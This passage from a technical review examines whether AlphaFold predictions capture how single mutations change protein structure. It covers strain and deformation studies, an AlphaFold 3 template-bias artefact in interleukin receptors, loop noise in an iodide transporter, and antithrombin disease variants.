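McBride and colleagues paired structures that differ by one to three mutations, and used pairs with identical sequences as a control. Factors other than mutations can change a crystal structure, so they left out protein complexes and paired two structures only if they had the same small molecules bound and came from crystals of similar acidity.

They measured the change around each residue as effective strain. For a given residue, they took every neighbour whose α-carbon lies within 13 Å in both structures and rotated one neighbourhood onto the other. The strain is then

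S = (1/n) × Σ |rⱼ − r′ⱼ| / |rⱼ|,

where n is the number of neighbours, rⱼ is the vector from the residue's α-carbon to that of neighbour j in the first structure, and r′ⱼ is the same vector in the second. A neighbour 10 Å away that shifts by 0.2 Å contributes 0.02 to the average.

Unlike RMSD, strain gives each residue its own value. The RMSD between two crystal structures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the RMSD between their predictions for mutant pairs, hardly more than the 0.08 for pairs with no mutation. McBride and colleagues think earlier studies found little partly because they relied on RMSD and pLDDT.

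One example is a bacterial gas-sensing protein in which glycine replaces alanine 71. In both the crystal structures and the predictions, the strain is highest at the mutation and fades with distance, and the two sets of values correlate along the chain. But the real mutant differs from the wild type by an RMSD of 1.6 Å, and the predicted one by only 0.3 Å.

Experimental noise limits any such comparison. Two crystal structures of the same protein, with no mutation, differ by an average strain of 0.018, or about 0.2 Å for a neighbour 10 Å away. Two AlphaFold 2 predictions of the same sequence differ by 0.005, and averaging many predictions reduces this to 0.001. McBride and colleagues therefore usually averaged 30 predictions per sequence. They also advise running AlphaFold without templates, because templates produced misleading predictions for one enzyme.

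Flexible parts of a protein vary between any two structures, so strain values from two pairs of structures correlate even without a mutation. To remove this effect, McBride and colleagues subtracted the average correlation for identical sequences from the average for mutant pairs. The difference was as large when they compared predictions with crystal structures as when they compared two sets of crystal structures. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 reproduced the pattern of a mutation's effect about as well as a repeat experiment would.

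That result concerns the pattern along a protein, but a geneticist also needs to know whether one mutation changes its surroundings more than another does. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 across proteins between predicted and real strain at the mutation site, so predicted strain explains about 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in real strain there.

AlphaFold 2 did capture two of the largest changes in the collection. In human lysozyme, replacing threonine 59 with tyrosine pushes a helix and the neighbouring sheets apart. In a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA and RNA, replacing valine 60 with histidine slightly kinks a helix. However, the pLDDT at the lysozyme mutation changed by only 0.04.

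But both mutants were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. Of the 17,813 pairs that McBride and colleagues compared, only 211 were in matched sets of structures that all postdate that data, and 153 of those were of one protein, bovine trypsin. The crystal comparison therefore can't show whether AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures or reproduced them from its training data.

### Predicted strain and measured traits

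Laboratory measurements of mutant function can avoid this problem, because most of the mutants have no published structure that AlphaFold could have been trained on. McBride and colleagues compared the strain between the predicted mutant and wild-type structures with the brightness of thousands of fluorescent proteins.

| Measured trait | Variants | Residue where strain was measured | Correlation with strain | Variance explained |
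|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue fluorescence | 8,191 | 65 | −0.93 | 86% |
| Red fluorescence | 8,191 | 218 | −0.76 | 58% |
| Green fluorescence | 2,312 | 59 | −0.67 | 45% |

The correlations are negative because variants with more strain tend to emit less light. They are far stronger than the correlation of 0.17 that Pak and colleagues found between green fluorescence and the change in pLDDT. None of the blue variants has a mutation at residue 65, which holds the light-emitting group, so AlphaFold 2 seems to capture how mutations elsewhere in the protein affect that group.

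These correlations would be hard to match in a clinic. McBride and colleagues had brightness data for every variant, so they could look for the residues where strain best predicted brightness. Someone with a new variant in a less familiar protein would not know which residues to examine. The 8,191 blue and red variants are also all combinations of the 13 substitutions that separate a blue protein from a red one. If AlphaFold 2 responds correctly to a few of these substitutions, the correlation will be high across thousands of variants.

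The enzyme PafA is closer to the clinical case because nearly all of its 1,036 mutants have just one substitution, mostly to glycine or valine. McBride and colleagues again found significant correlations with how well the enzyme works and how well it folds, but they were weaker than for the fluorescent proteins.

McBride and colleagues suggest that a change of shape predicts brightness because evolution has tuned the wild type's structure, so almost any departure from it does harm. When they compared mutants with each other instead of with the wild type, the correlations became much weaker. The correlations also held only up to about eight mutations from the wild type, but a patient's single substitution is well within that range.

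A follow-up, *AI-predicted protein deformation encodes energy landscape perturbation* (McBride and Tlusty, 2023), compared predicted strain with measured changes in stability (ΔΔG) for 2,499 single mutations. It added up the strain over all residues within 15 Å of each mutation. The rank correlation between this sum and ΔΔG was 0.36. It was 0.41 when the sign of ΔΔG was ignored, because strain is never negative and can't distinguish stabilising mutations from destabilising ones. The correlation was often higher within single proteins, for instance 0.57 for 491 mutants of an enzyme that cuts DNA and RNA.

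So ordinary AlphaFold 2 models contain some information about stability, more than the changes in pLDDT that Pak and colleagues tested. The strain performed almost as well as the energy program FoldX, though not as well as ddMut. But McBride and Tlusty also found that the number of residues around the mutation has a correlation of 0.30 with ΔΔG, and counting them doesn't require predicting the mutant's structure. Since they added up strain over all nearby residues, the total tends to be larger in the crowded core of a protein, and crowding alone probably explains some of its correlation with ΔΔG.

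### A baseline that ignores the mutation

Liu and colleagues accounted for natural variation differently. They collected 6,967 pairs of a wild type and a single mutant, with 27,200 wild-type and 16,176 mutant structures in all. They required at least five crystal structures of every wild type, so they could measure how much each residue's surroundings vary without a mutation.

Their measure, local deformation, is similar to strain but uses distances only:

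D = √[Σ(dⱼ − d′ⱼ)²/N],

where dⱼ is the distance from the residue's α-carbon to that of neighbour j in one structure, d′ⱼ is the same distance in the other, and N is the number of residues in direct contact with it. If every distance changes by 0.3 Å, D is 0.3 Å.

Liu and colleagues averaged D over all pairs of one mutant and one wild-type structure (D_mut), and separately over all pairs of wild-type structures (D_wt). Five wild-type structures make ten such pairs. The normalised deformation is the ratio

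D_mut / D_wt.

A value of 1 means that the mutant differs from the wild type no more than wild-type structures differ from each other. Suppose D_mut is 0.5 Å at two mutation sites, one in a flexible loop where D_wt is 0.5 Å and the other in a rigid core where D_wt is 0.1 Å. The first mutation has no measurable effect on the structure around it, while the second causes a change five times as large as the usual variation between wild-type structures at that site.

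At the mutation site, the ratio averaged about 2, but for many mutations it was close to 1. The ratio fell by about 30% within 3 Å of the site and levelled off slightly above 1 beyond 12 to 15 Å. The effect of a typical mutation is therefore small and local, which agrees with the range of about 14 Å that McBride and colleagues found in crystal structures.

Liu and colleagues then predicted every mutant with AlphaFold 3, using up to 20 random seeds, and calculated the deformation between each predicted mutant and the real wild-type structures. They took logarithms of all these quantities before computing the correlations.

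| Quantity compared with the real deformation at the mutation site | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deformation, not normalised | about 0.75 | 56% |
| Variation among wild-type structures | comparably high | similar |
| Predicted deformation, both sides normalised | about 0.55 | 30% |
| The same, for the mutations that deform the protein most | about 0.2 | 4% |

The 0.75 is not a success, because the variation among wild-type structures predicts the mutant's deformation about as well (second row), even though it contains no information about the mutation. Both figures are high because a flexible site will differ between almost any two structures. Normalising removes most of this effect and lowers the explained variance from 56% to 30%.

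Even 0.55 may overstate how much AlphaFold 3 predicts about mutations, because both sides of the comparison share the denominator D_wt. Imagine that its predictions contained no information about the mutation, and that each of the three measured quantities (on a log scale) were simply the site's flexibility plus independent noise with variance σ². If flexibility accounted for 75% of the variance, every pair of quantities would have a correlation of 0.75. Dividing by D_wt would cancel out the flexibility but put the same noise from D_wt into both ratios. Their correlation would then be

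σ²/(σ² + σ²) = 0.5.

That is close to the observed 0.55, so some of the 30% could have nothing to do with the mutation. Running the wild-type sequences through the same calculation would show how much. The similarity between the two values doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 predicts nothing, because the real noise levels are unknown and D_wt may well be less noisy than the other two.

### The mutations that change a structure most

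Liu and colleagues measured how far D_mut exceeds D_wt for each mutation, in standard deviations of the differences among wild-type structures. For mutations more than five standard deviations above the average, the correlation dropped to about 0.2. This drop matters more for clinical purposes than the overall correlation, because a prediction of structural damage is most useful when the damage is large.

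One example is a potassium channel in which asparagine replaces aspartate at residue 51. The two side chains are almost the same size, but asparagine has no charge. In the crystal structures, the backbone and neighbouring side chains shift, and the deformation near the mutation is well above the variation among the wild-type structures. AlphaFold 3's model of the mutant differs from the wild-type structures at every residue by about as much as they differ from each other, so AlphaFold 3 has in effect predicted the wild-type structure.

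Sauer, Zeng and colleagues (2011) deposited this mutant in the PDB as *Crystal Structure of NaK Channel D66Y Mutant*, but D66Y is a different substitution, tyrosine in place of aspartate 66. Probably the "wild type" in the comparison is itself an engineered channel that already has this tyrosine, and Liu and colleagues number the residues differently. They define a wild type as a sequence with at least five crystal structures, which needn't be the natural sequence. This doesn't affect the test of AlphaFold 3, but it means that some of the pairs are less like a patient's variant than the term "wild type" suggests.

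Several checks support the main result. Restricting the analysis to predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90 didn't improve the correlation, which fell somewhat faster than in the full set as the mutations became more disruptive. A high-confidence model of a mutant is therefore no more likely to show the right change. Using more random seeds made no difference, and Boltz-2 gave similar results to AlphaFold 3.

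The check on unseen sequences gave the most worrying result. For 181 mutants deposited after January 2023 with no exact match in AlphaFold 3's training or validation data, the correlation was lower throughout and became negative for the most disruptive mutations. The sample is small, and the negative correlation rests on even fewer proteins. Still, a patient's variant usually has no published structure, so these 181 mutants resemble it more than the others do. Their wild types may well have been in the training data, which should have made the task easier.

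Liu and colleagues found that solvent exposure, the share of a residue's surface that water can reach, is a simple physical quantity that does track large deformations. They summed the changes in exposure around each mutation and normalised the total by the variation among wild-type structures. The normalised total had a correlation of about 0.6 with normalised deformation, and the correlation stayed near that level for the most disruptive mutations.

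However, calculating the change in exposure requires the mutant's structure, which the prediction was supposed to supply. The 0.6 also can't be compared fairly with AlphaFold 3's score, because exposure and deformation both come from the same mutant crystal structures, and a loop that moves in the crystal will usually change both. The result is more useful as a target for new methods. Liu and colleagues suggest training models to predict exposure changes directly from the sequence, and training on pairs of wild-type and mutant structures so that a model learns the difference between them.

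### How both studies can be right

The overall figures hardly conflict. McBride and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 at the mutation site with AlphaFold 2, and Liu and colleagues found 0.55 with AlphaFold 3 using a different measure. Both figures are well above zero but far too low for judging a single variant. The title *AlphaFold2 Can Predict Single-Mutation Effects* is stronger than the paper's claim, which concerns averages over many proteins. McBride and colleagues write that validating predictions for single proteins will take more precise experiments.

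McBride and colleagues report better agreement when a mutation has a large effect, while Liu and colleagues report worse agreement. These findings seem contradictory, but the two studies correlated different things. McBride and colleagues compared the pattern of strain along one protein at a time, and that pattern is easier to match when a large effect stands out from the noise. Liu and colleagues compared the amount of deformation at the mutation site across thousands of proteins. AlphaFold could correctly predict that the change is greatest near the mutation but get its size wrong, as it did for the gas-sensing protein.

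The choice of reference structure also matters. McBride and colleagues compared a predicted mutant with a predicted wild type, so any error that AlphaFold makes in both cancels out. Liu and colleagues compared the predicted mutant with real wild-type structures. If AlphaFold 3 misplaces a loop by 0.5 Å with or without the mutation, they count this error as predicted deformation. Their correlations may therefore be lower than if they had compared two predictions.

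The way Liu and colleagues selected mutations may also explain some of the fall to 0.2. Keeping only the extreme cases usually lowers a correlation, because the remaining cases differ less from one another. That can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation with solvent exposure persisted after the same selection. Also, unlike McBride and colleagues' filters, the filters they describe don't require the mutant and the wild type to have the same small molecules bound. A ligand or crystal packing could have caused a few of the largest deformations, and AlphaFold 3 would be correct not to predict those from the mutation.

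These objections make the exact figure of 0.2 uncertain, but they don't show that the predictions are reliable. They can't easily explain why AlphaFold 3's model of the channel mutant looks like the wild type, and the same thing happened when Masters and colleagues replaced whole binding pockets. The best reading of both studies is that AlphaFold often places a mutation's effect in the right part of the protein and can rank mild effects to some extent, but tends to miss or underestimate severe ones.

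### Which mutants end up in crystals

Every mutant in these comparisons folded well enough to crystallise, so the correlations can't show how well AlphaFold predicts the effects of the variants that do the most structural damage. McBride and colleagues make no claim about whether a mutant will fold into its predicted structure.

McBride and colleagues do suggest a way to use the bias. For L198A in Rad23, one of the unfolded mutants that Buel and Walters tested, they found that the predicted strain at the mutation was higher than at 97% of the mutation sites in crystal structures. They argue that because so few crystallised mutants are this strained, a predicted strain this large might be a warning that the protein will not fold. The idea is reasonable, but so far it is based on one mutant, and they leave it for future work.

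The sites of the mutations are also unrepresentative of disease variants, which are often in the protein's core or active site. Liu and colleagues found that the mutated residues in their collection tend to be more exposed to water, and in more flexible places, than the rest of the protein. They think this is because researchers usually put mutations where the protein will tolerate them.

This could make AlphaFold look better or worse than it would on disease variants. McBride and colleagues found better agreement in rigid regions, which suggests AlphaFold would do better in the core. But a substitution in a tightly packed core is more likely to cause the kind of large change that AlphaFold 3 missed.

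Some harmful variants are absent for other reasons. McBride and colleagues excluded all protein complexes, and Liu and colleagues excluded those made of different proteins, so the data would not show the effect of a mutation that breaks contact with a partner protein. Well-studied proteins are also heavily over-represented. Before McBride and colleagues thinned their data, about 70,000 of their 90,000 pairs came from one fungal enzyme. They repeated the analysis with at most ten examples from each group of similar proteins, and their main result held.

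### Why a small change can still cause disease

In Liu and colleagues' crystal structures, many single mutations change the nearby structure no more than it varies between repeat experiments, so even a perfect prediction would often show almost no deformation. A mutation can cause disease without changing the protein's own shape much, as the sickle-cell mutation does.

Effective strain and local deformation both use only α-carbons, so they also miss damage confined to side chains, such as the loss of a chemical group that an enzyme needs for its reaction. *Analysis of AlphaFold2 for Modeling Structures of Wildtype and Variant Protein Sequences* (Kabir, Inan and Shehu, 2022) examined side chains in 342 variants of 15 proteins with known structures. AlphaFold 2's backbones were within about 1 Å of the experimental ones for both variants and wild types. Errors in the side chain at the mutation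 site ranged from 0 to 2 Å, and pLDDT didn't indicate which side chains were wrong.

Predicted structures rarely change much for known disease variants. In *Evaluating the Performance of Protein Structure Prediction in Detecting Structural Changes*, Lai and Chen ran 967 protein sequences with pathogenic variants from ClinVar through AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold and ESMFold. They had chosen variants that were at conserved positions and that older programs rated as damaging. Most of the predicted mutants were nearly identical to the predicted wild type, with a TM-score above 0.9. The TM-score would miss a local change, and without crystal structures of the mutants nobody knows how many of them change shape. But because these variants cause disease, treating an unchanged prediction as a sign of harmlessness would have been wrong for most of them.

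A large predicted difference can mislead too. In 26 of Lai and Chen's cases, AlphaFold's confidence was reasonably high (a pLDDT above 70), but the mutant and wild-type predictions had a TM-score below 0.5, which normally means a different fold. Nineteen of these were variants of the DNA-repair protein MLH1, which has two folded parts joined by a disordered stretch. AlphaFold placed the two parts at different angles in the mutant and wild-type predictions, but the fold within each part was much the same.

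## Disease variants of the interleukin-11 and interleukin-6 receptors

A difference between a wild-type and a mutant prediction can also come from how AlphaFold 3 selects its inputs. *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations* (Lokau, Ramón Roth and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in the human interleukin-11 and interleukin-6 receptors. The difference was statistically significant and appeared in every group of variants tested, but it was unrelated to the mutations' effects on the protein.

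### The receptors and the laboratory evidence

Interleukin-11 and interleukin-6 are cytokines, small proteins that carry signals between cells. Each binds to its own receptor on the surface of a target cell, and the cytokine and receptor together recruit the protein gp130, which passes the signal into the cell. Outside the cell, each receptor has three domains in a row, called D1, D2 and D3.

The skull needs interleukin-11 signalling to grow normally. Flexible joints called sutures separate a child's skull bones, and most stay open until early adulthood. In craniosynostosis, one or more sutures close too early, which can leave the brain too little room. Estimates range from one in 2,500 newborns to one in 1,400, according to *The interleukin-11 receptor variant p.W307R results in craniosynostosis in humans* (Ahmad, Lokau and colleagues, 2023). Variants in more than 90 genes can cause the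 condition. The form caused by variants in the interleukin-11 receptor gene is recessive, so a patient must inherit a faulty copy from each parent.

Ahmad and colleagues studied two siblings whose interleukin-11 receptor has an arginine instead of tryptophan 307 (W307R). Cultured cells made as much of the mutant receptor as of the normal one, but none of the mutant was detectable on the cell surface. The team also tested cells that need a suitable cytokine signal to survive. Interleukin-11 made these cells grow if they had the normal receptor, but not if they had W307R, whatever the dose. The W307R cells did grow when given a molecule that activates gp130 without this receptor, so the rest of the signalling pathway was intact.

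The probable reason is misfolding. In D3, alternating arginines and tryptophans form a "zipper" that the domain needs to fold. Agthe, Brügge and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Mutations in Craniosynostosis Patients Cause Defective Interleukin-11 Receptor Maturation*, that breaking this zipper makes the receptor misfold and keeps it inside the cell. Ahmad and colleagues saw on the crystal structure of the normal receptor that tryptophan 307 belongs to the same zipper, and they suspected the same fault. Their later results in cells were consistent with this. The structure of the normal protein, in this case an experimental one, was therefore a good guide to the mutation's probable effect. Nobody has a structure of the mutant, so its misfolding is inferred from its retention in the cell.

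### Mutants that resemble the normal receptor too closely

Lokau and colleagues collected all 15 single-substitution variants of the interleukin-11 receptor that they knew to be associated with craniosynostosis. Laboratory tests had shown for only some of these that the receptor stays inside the cell. The researchers added two kinds of controls and two variants of the interleukin-6 receptor linked to immunodeficiency, allergy and abnormal inflammation.

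| Receptor | Pathogenic variants | Benign variants | Random mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-11 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| Interleukin-6 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The seven benign variants of the interleukin-11 receptor came from gnomAD, a public database of genetic variation. For each variant, at least one person in the database carries two copies. For a recessive disease, that is reasonable evidence that a variant is harmless, though not proof. Laboratory tests had confirmed that two of the seven are harmless. For each random mutant, a program picked one substitution anywhere in the three domains.

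The crystal structures of both receptors cover only domains D1 to D3, so the team trimmed the sequences to those domains and ran them through the public AlphaFold 3 server with default settings. For most comparisons they made 25 models of each sequence, five from each of five random seeds. They calculated the RMSD over all α-carbons between each model and the crystal structure of the normal receptor. They also counted the α-carbon pairs that remained after a program repeatedly dropped the worst-fitting pairs until all the rest lay within 2 Å. A closer match gives a lower RMSD and leaves more pairs.

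AlphaFold 3's models of all 15 pathogenic variants were closer to the crystal structure of the corresponding normal receptor than its wild-type model was. The same was true of the seven benign variants, the five natural variants of the interleukin-6 receptor and the 20 random mutants. If AlphaFold 3 detected the damage, the models of the pathogenic variants should have been further from the crystal structure than the wild-type model.

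Lokau and colleagues' expectation was open to question, because a variant can stop a receptor from working without moving the backbone much, and AlphaFold can't show a protein that fails to fold. But no theory of how mutations do harm predicts that 47 different substitutions would all make a model look more like the normal protein. Without the benign and random mutants, a researcher would have seen a consistent difference between the 15 pathogenic models and the wild-type model and could have mistaken it for structural damage.

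The location of the differences also cast doubt on whether the mutations caused them. When the team compared one domain at a time, D2 differed significantly from the wild-type model in every pathogenic variant, including the five with mutations in D1. Most of the differences in D3 were likewise unrelated to the mutation's location. In pairs of crystal structures, the effect of a mutation fades within about 15 Å, so a mutation is unlikely to cause changes throughout a neighbouring domain.

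### How one letter changes the templates

By default, AlphaFold 3 uses up to four templates, and Lokau and colleagues checked which ones it had chosen. The crystal structure of the normal interleukin-11 receptor is PDB entry 6o4p, and that of the interleukin-6 receptor is PDB entry 1n26.

| Input sequence | Templates used |
|---|---|
| Interleukin-11 receptor, wild type | 1n26, 5fuc, 7dc8, 3ew3 |
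| Interleukin-11 receptor, all 22 natural variants | **6o4p**, 1n26, 5fuc, 7dc8 |
| Interleukin-6 receptor, wild type | 5fuc, 7dc8, 1p9m, 6o4p |
| Interleukin-6 receptor, all 5 natural variants | **1n26**, 5fuc, 7dc8, 1p9m |

For each receptor, AlphaFold 3 used the best-matching template for every variant but not for the wild type. The mutant models were then compared with that same template structure, so their close match to it is unsurprising.

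The likely cause is the filter described earlier for AlphaFold 2, which rejects a template if its sequence is identical to all or part of the input and covers nearly the whole input. Mintlify's *Data pipeline*, an unofficial guide to AlphaFold 3's code, gives the coverage threshold as 95%. The trimmed interleukin-11 receptor has 296 residues, and its crystal structure has the same sequence, so the filter removes that structure from the wild-type run. A mutant still matches the crystal structure at 295 of 296 positions (99.7%), but the filter allows the structure as a template because the match is no longer exact.

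If this explanation is right, the artefact depends on how much of the protein sequence a researcher enters. The full interleukin-11 receptor extends beyond residue 360, so the crystal structure covers at most about 80% of it. With the full sequence as input, the structure should pass the filter for both the wild type and the mutants. Trimming the sequence to match the crystal structure, a sensible step before comparing the two, probably triggered the problem here. The artefact also requires a nearly complete structure of the normal protein in the PDB, so it is most likely in well-studied proteins.

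The same rule could have helped AlphaFold 3 in Gomez and Baylink's catalase test. The enzyme they modelled differs from the older strain's version at four positions, so the older crystal structures could have passed the filter and served as templates.

AlphaFold 3 was probably also trained on both receptor structures, since they came out before 30 September 2021, the cut-off that *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* gives for both training data and templates. Even so, the wild-type models, made without the best template, fitted the crystal structures less well. Training on a structure evidently helps AlphaFold 3 less than having it as an input.

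Lokau and colleagues tested their explanation by treating the wild type and the mutants the same way. When they switched templates off, the differences disappeared, except that one mutant of the interleukin-11 receptor still differed in the number of matching pairs. This difference was probably due to chance. The test involved six sets of comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, so the risk of at least one was about 26% if the sets were independent. When they instead gave every sequence the same fixed templates, no significant differences remained. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that unequal use of templates caused the original differences.

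### What is left for the disease variants

Lokau and colleagues show the runs without templates only for the 20 random mutants, and the runs with fixed templates appear to cover the same 20. The pathogenic variants therefore seem to lack the control that matters most for them. Their apparent difference from the wild type very likely has the same cause, since their templates changed in the same way, but it could still mask a small, real effect of one disease mutation.

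The default runs do allow one fair comparison, between the pathogenic and benign variants of the interleukin-11 receptor, because all 22 natural variants had the same four templates. Both groups shifted in the same direction, and nothing in the results separates them. This does not prove that there is no difference, because the team tested each variant against the wild type and never tested the two groups against each other. An RMSD over three whole domains would also hide local damage, and the models may have been biased towards the normal shape because every variant had the normal receptor's structure as a template. Removing the templates might not have revealed much more, however, since even Feldman and colleagues' heavily mutated proteins mostly kept their predicted fold without them.

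Two pathogenic variants, G110C and P221R, did stand out in AlphaFold 3's confidence scores. Confidence in how the domains sit relative to one another was lower for both, and local confidence also fell for P221R. Both residues lie at the boundary between two domains, so the drop makes physical sense. But a test based on these drops would have missed 13 of the 15 pathogenic variants. The drops are also weak evidence of any link with disease, because two variants picked at random from the 22 would both be pathogenic 45% of the time.

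AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score, pTM, was no better. For the interleukin-11 receptor, it was slightly lower for the benign variants than for the wild type, even though the wild-type model was less accurate. For the interleukin-6 receptor, it was slightly higher for both the pathogenic and the benign variants than for the wild type.

### AlphaMissense on the same variants

AlphaMissense, which scores variants without predicting a mutant structure, separated the groups better. Lokau and colleagues looked up its classifications for all 27 natural variants.

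| Variants | Likely pathogenic | Ambiguous | Likely benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-11 receptor, 15 pathogenic | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Interleukin-11 receptor, 7 benign | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Interleukin-6 receptor, 2 pathogenic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interleukin-6 receptor, 3 benign | 0 | 1 | 2 |

AlphaMissense classified 17 of the 27 variants correctly and called none of the ten benign ones pathogenic. With so few benign variants, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 26%.

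The missed variants are the greater worry, because a doctor might take "likely benign" as an all-clear. Five of the 17 pathogenic variants were labelled likely benign, and they made up 5 of the 12 variants with that label. That share would be lower where most variants are harmless. The sample is too small for a precise error rate. For the interleukin-11 receptor, for example, detecting 9 of 15 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 36% to 80%.

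### Shifting loops in an iodide transporter

Predicted differences can also arise by chance, especially in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The sodium/iodide symporter carries iodide into cells, and variants in it can cause congenital hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid from birth. In *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaFold/OpenFold prediction of experimentally unresolved proteins through novel metrics*, Díaz, Orschanski and colleagues (2026) predicted the structures of the normal transporter and 180 single-substitution variants using several versions of AlphaFold 2, its open reimplementation OpenFold, and the AlphaFold 3 server.

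For each variant, the researchers superimposed the mutant model on the wild-type model from the same program, aligning only residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, and measured how far each α-carbon had moved. The overall fold hardly changed. The largest shifts were in loops with a pLDDT below 50, wherever the mutation was. For example, the models differed mainly in the flexible loops both for a substitution at arginine 124, in a region with a pLDDT of 94, and for one at arginine 506, in a loop with a pLDDT of 27.

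Díaz and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the mutation that spreads through the structure to the loops. A simpler explanation is that AlphaFold can barely determine where these loops belong, so it places them differently each time. Their own comparison of programs supports this, because different programs placed some residues in the low-confidence regions more than 60 Å apart even when given the same sequence.

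Telling the two explanations apart would require predicting the normal transporter many times and measuring how much its loops differ between runs. Díaz and colleagues report no such baseline. They also don't compare benign with pathogenic variants, although their collection includes both. Without these comparisons, the shifts aren't evidence that a variant affects the protein.

AlphaFold 3 showed the largest shifts. Díaz and colleagues describe this as greater sensitivity to mutations, but the model may only be noisier. Its developers warn that it can produce spurious structure in disordered regions, and Díaz and colleagues suggest that its diffusion process may explain some of the variation they saw in loops. They found the same pattern in 29 variants of two related glucose transporters and in 13 variants of three cancer-related proteins. The well-structured parts of IDH1, a compact enzyme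 and one of the three cancer-related proteins, barely moved.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Running more random seeds would reveal the problem with the loops, because the wild-type models would differ from one another as much as from the mutants, but it would not reveal the problem with the receptors. AlphaFold 3 picks its templates before the random part of the prediction begins, so all 25 wild-type models shared the same disadvantage, and the small spread among them made the artefact look more significant.

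The wild type and the mutant therefore need identical templates. In the downloadable version of AlphaFold 3, a user can supply the same templates for every sequence or, according to Mintlify, switch them off by entering an empty list. Running without templates is usually better for studying a mutation, because a fixed set that includes the normal structure may bias every model towards that structure. McBride and colleagues gave similar advice for AlphaFold 2.

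The alignments for the wild type and mutant should match too. A user who supplies templates must also supply the alignment, and Lokau and colleagues took theirs from a separate default run for each sequence. These alignments could differ slightly, and EMBL-EBI notes that changing the alignment can change the predicted structure. Reusing the wild type's alignment and changing only the mutated letter in the top row is stricter. This won't make AlphaFold more sensitive to the mutation, but it removes another source of false differences.

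Lokau and colleagues recommend predicting only the wild-type structure, introducing the mutation into that model, and using other programs to let the side chains and backbone adjust or to simulate the protein's motion. Both structures then start from the same model, so template choice can't cause differences between them. The result depends on how accurate the wild-type model is and how well the other programs estimate energies.

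If a researcher predicts both the wild-type and mutant structures, each needs several seeds. The differences among the wild-type models show how large a difference between wild type and mutant must be to be meaningful. Five models from one seed are much less useful for this than models from five seeds. For antibody complexes, AlphaFold 3's developers found that one model per seed gave about the same results as five, so most of the useful variation came from the seeds. Lokau and colleagues' comparison of single domains used only five models per variant, so its significance tests deserve less weight than those on the whole receptors.

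A patient's variant should also be compared with other mutants of the same protein. Comparing it with random mutants tests whether the predicted difference is specific to that variant or appears with any substitution. Some random mutants may themselves be harmful, so known benign variants are needed to test whether the difference is related to harm. Ten controls of either kind are enough to reveal an artefact as uniform as the one in the receptors, but too few to single out one variant with much confidence, because a variant no different from the controls would still have a 1 in 11 chance of showing the largest shift. With 19 controls, that chance falls to 1 in 20.

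## Antithrombin variants that change the protein's shape

Good controls can expose a false difference between mutant and wild-type models, but they can't recover a real difference that AlphaFold misses. Antithrombin is a hard test of whether AlphaFold predicts real differences, because some disease variants push the protein into a different stable shape.

### A protein built like a mousetrap

Antithrombin circulates in the blood and limits clotting by disabling thrombin and several other clotting enzymes. People with too little working antithrombin tend to develop repeated blood clots in their veins, starting early in life. One faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause the deficiency, which affects 0.02% to 0.2% of people, according to *Full-length antithrombin frameshift variant with aberrant C-terminus causes endoplasmic reticulum retention*.

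Antithrombin is a serpin, a family of proteins most of which inhibit protein-cutting enzymes. In its working shape, called the native shape, a stretch of the chain called the reactive loop sticks out as bait beside a sheet of five strands. When an enzyme cuts the loop, the loop snaps into the sheet as a sixth strand and drags the enzyme with it, deforming and trapping it. *Anticoagulant SERPINs* explains that the loop has to insert quickly, or the enzyme finishes its reaction and escapes.

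The trap works because the native shape is strained and the six-stranded shape is much more stable. But the loop can also slip into the sheet without being cut, which leaves the protein in an inactive latent form. If the loop slips into another molecule's sheet instead, it joins the two molecules, and longer chains formed this way are called polymers. Mutations can make either kind of insertion more likely. Similarly, the Z variant of α₁-antitrypsin, a related serpin, forms polymers. Up to 1 in 40 northern Europeans carry this variant, according to Lowen, Waudby and Irving (2025).

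Most proteins are at their most stable in the native shape, so a mutation's effect on folding stability says a good deal about the harm it does. In a serpin, the speed of the switch matters too. Normal α₁-antitrypsin turns latent by itself over days to weeks, as *All-atom simulations reveal how single point mutations promote serpin misfolding* (2017) notes. An energy barrier holds it back, and a mutation that lowers the barrier by x kcal/mol speeds up the switch by a factor of

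e^(x/RT).

With x = 3, the factor is about 126 at body temperature, so a switch that took two weeks on average would take under three hours. The native and latent structures could both be unchanged.

### Five variants from 350 patients

*Analysis of AlphaFold and molecular dynamics structure predictions of mutations in serpins* (Garrido-Rodríguez, Carmena-Bargueño and colleagues, 2024) tested five variants from a cohort of 350 unrelated patients with antithrombin deficiency, whom the group had recruited over 23 years. The researchers chose variants that reach the blood plasma and that laboratories had already studied closely. Three are missense variants. The other two insert residues, a larger change to the sequence that should make AlphaFold more likely to predict a change in structure.

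The table gives each variant's activity against a clotting enzyme, its amount in plasma, and how much AlphaFold's model of it differs from AlphaFold's model of the normal protein. This difference is measured as RMSD, excluding flexible parts.

| Variant | Carriers | Activity (% of normal) | Amount (% of normal) | Laboratory evidence | RMSD from the wild-type model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arg79Cys | 19 | 43 | 92 | Weak binding to heparin | 0.30 Å |
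| Pro112Ser | 1 | 50 | 55 | Linked pairs of molecules, a sign of polymers | 0.32 Å |
| Met283Val | 1 | 76 | 98 | More of the latent form | 0.38 Å |
| Four extra residues at position 352 | 5 | 48 | 58 | Linked pairs of molecules | 0.50 Å |
| Ten residues in place of two at positions 241 and 242 | 1 | 57 | 80 | Crystal structure with an extra strand | 0.35 Å |

Carriers also have a normal copy of the gene, which should supply about 50% of both the normal amount and the normal activity. The variant supplies the rest. By this rough calculation, hardly any Pro112Ser antithrombin reaches the plasma. Plenty of Arg79Cys antithrombin reaches it but contributes no activity in the test. Met283Val supplies about 48 percentage points of the amount and 26 of the activity, so perhaps half of its molecules still work. These figures are only estimates, because three of the variants had only one carrier each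 and levels vary among healthy people.

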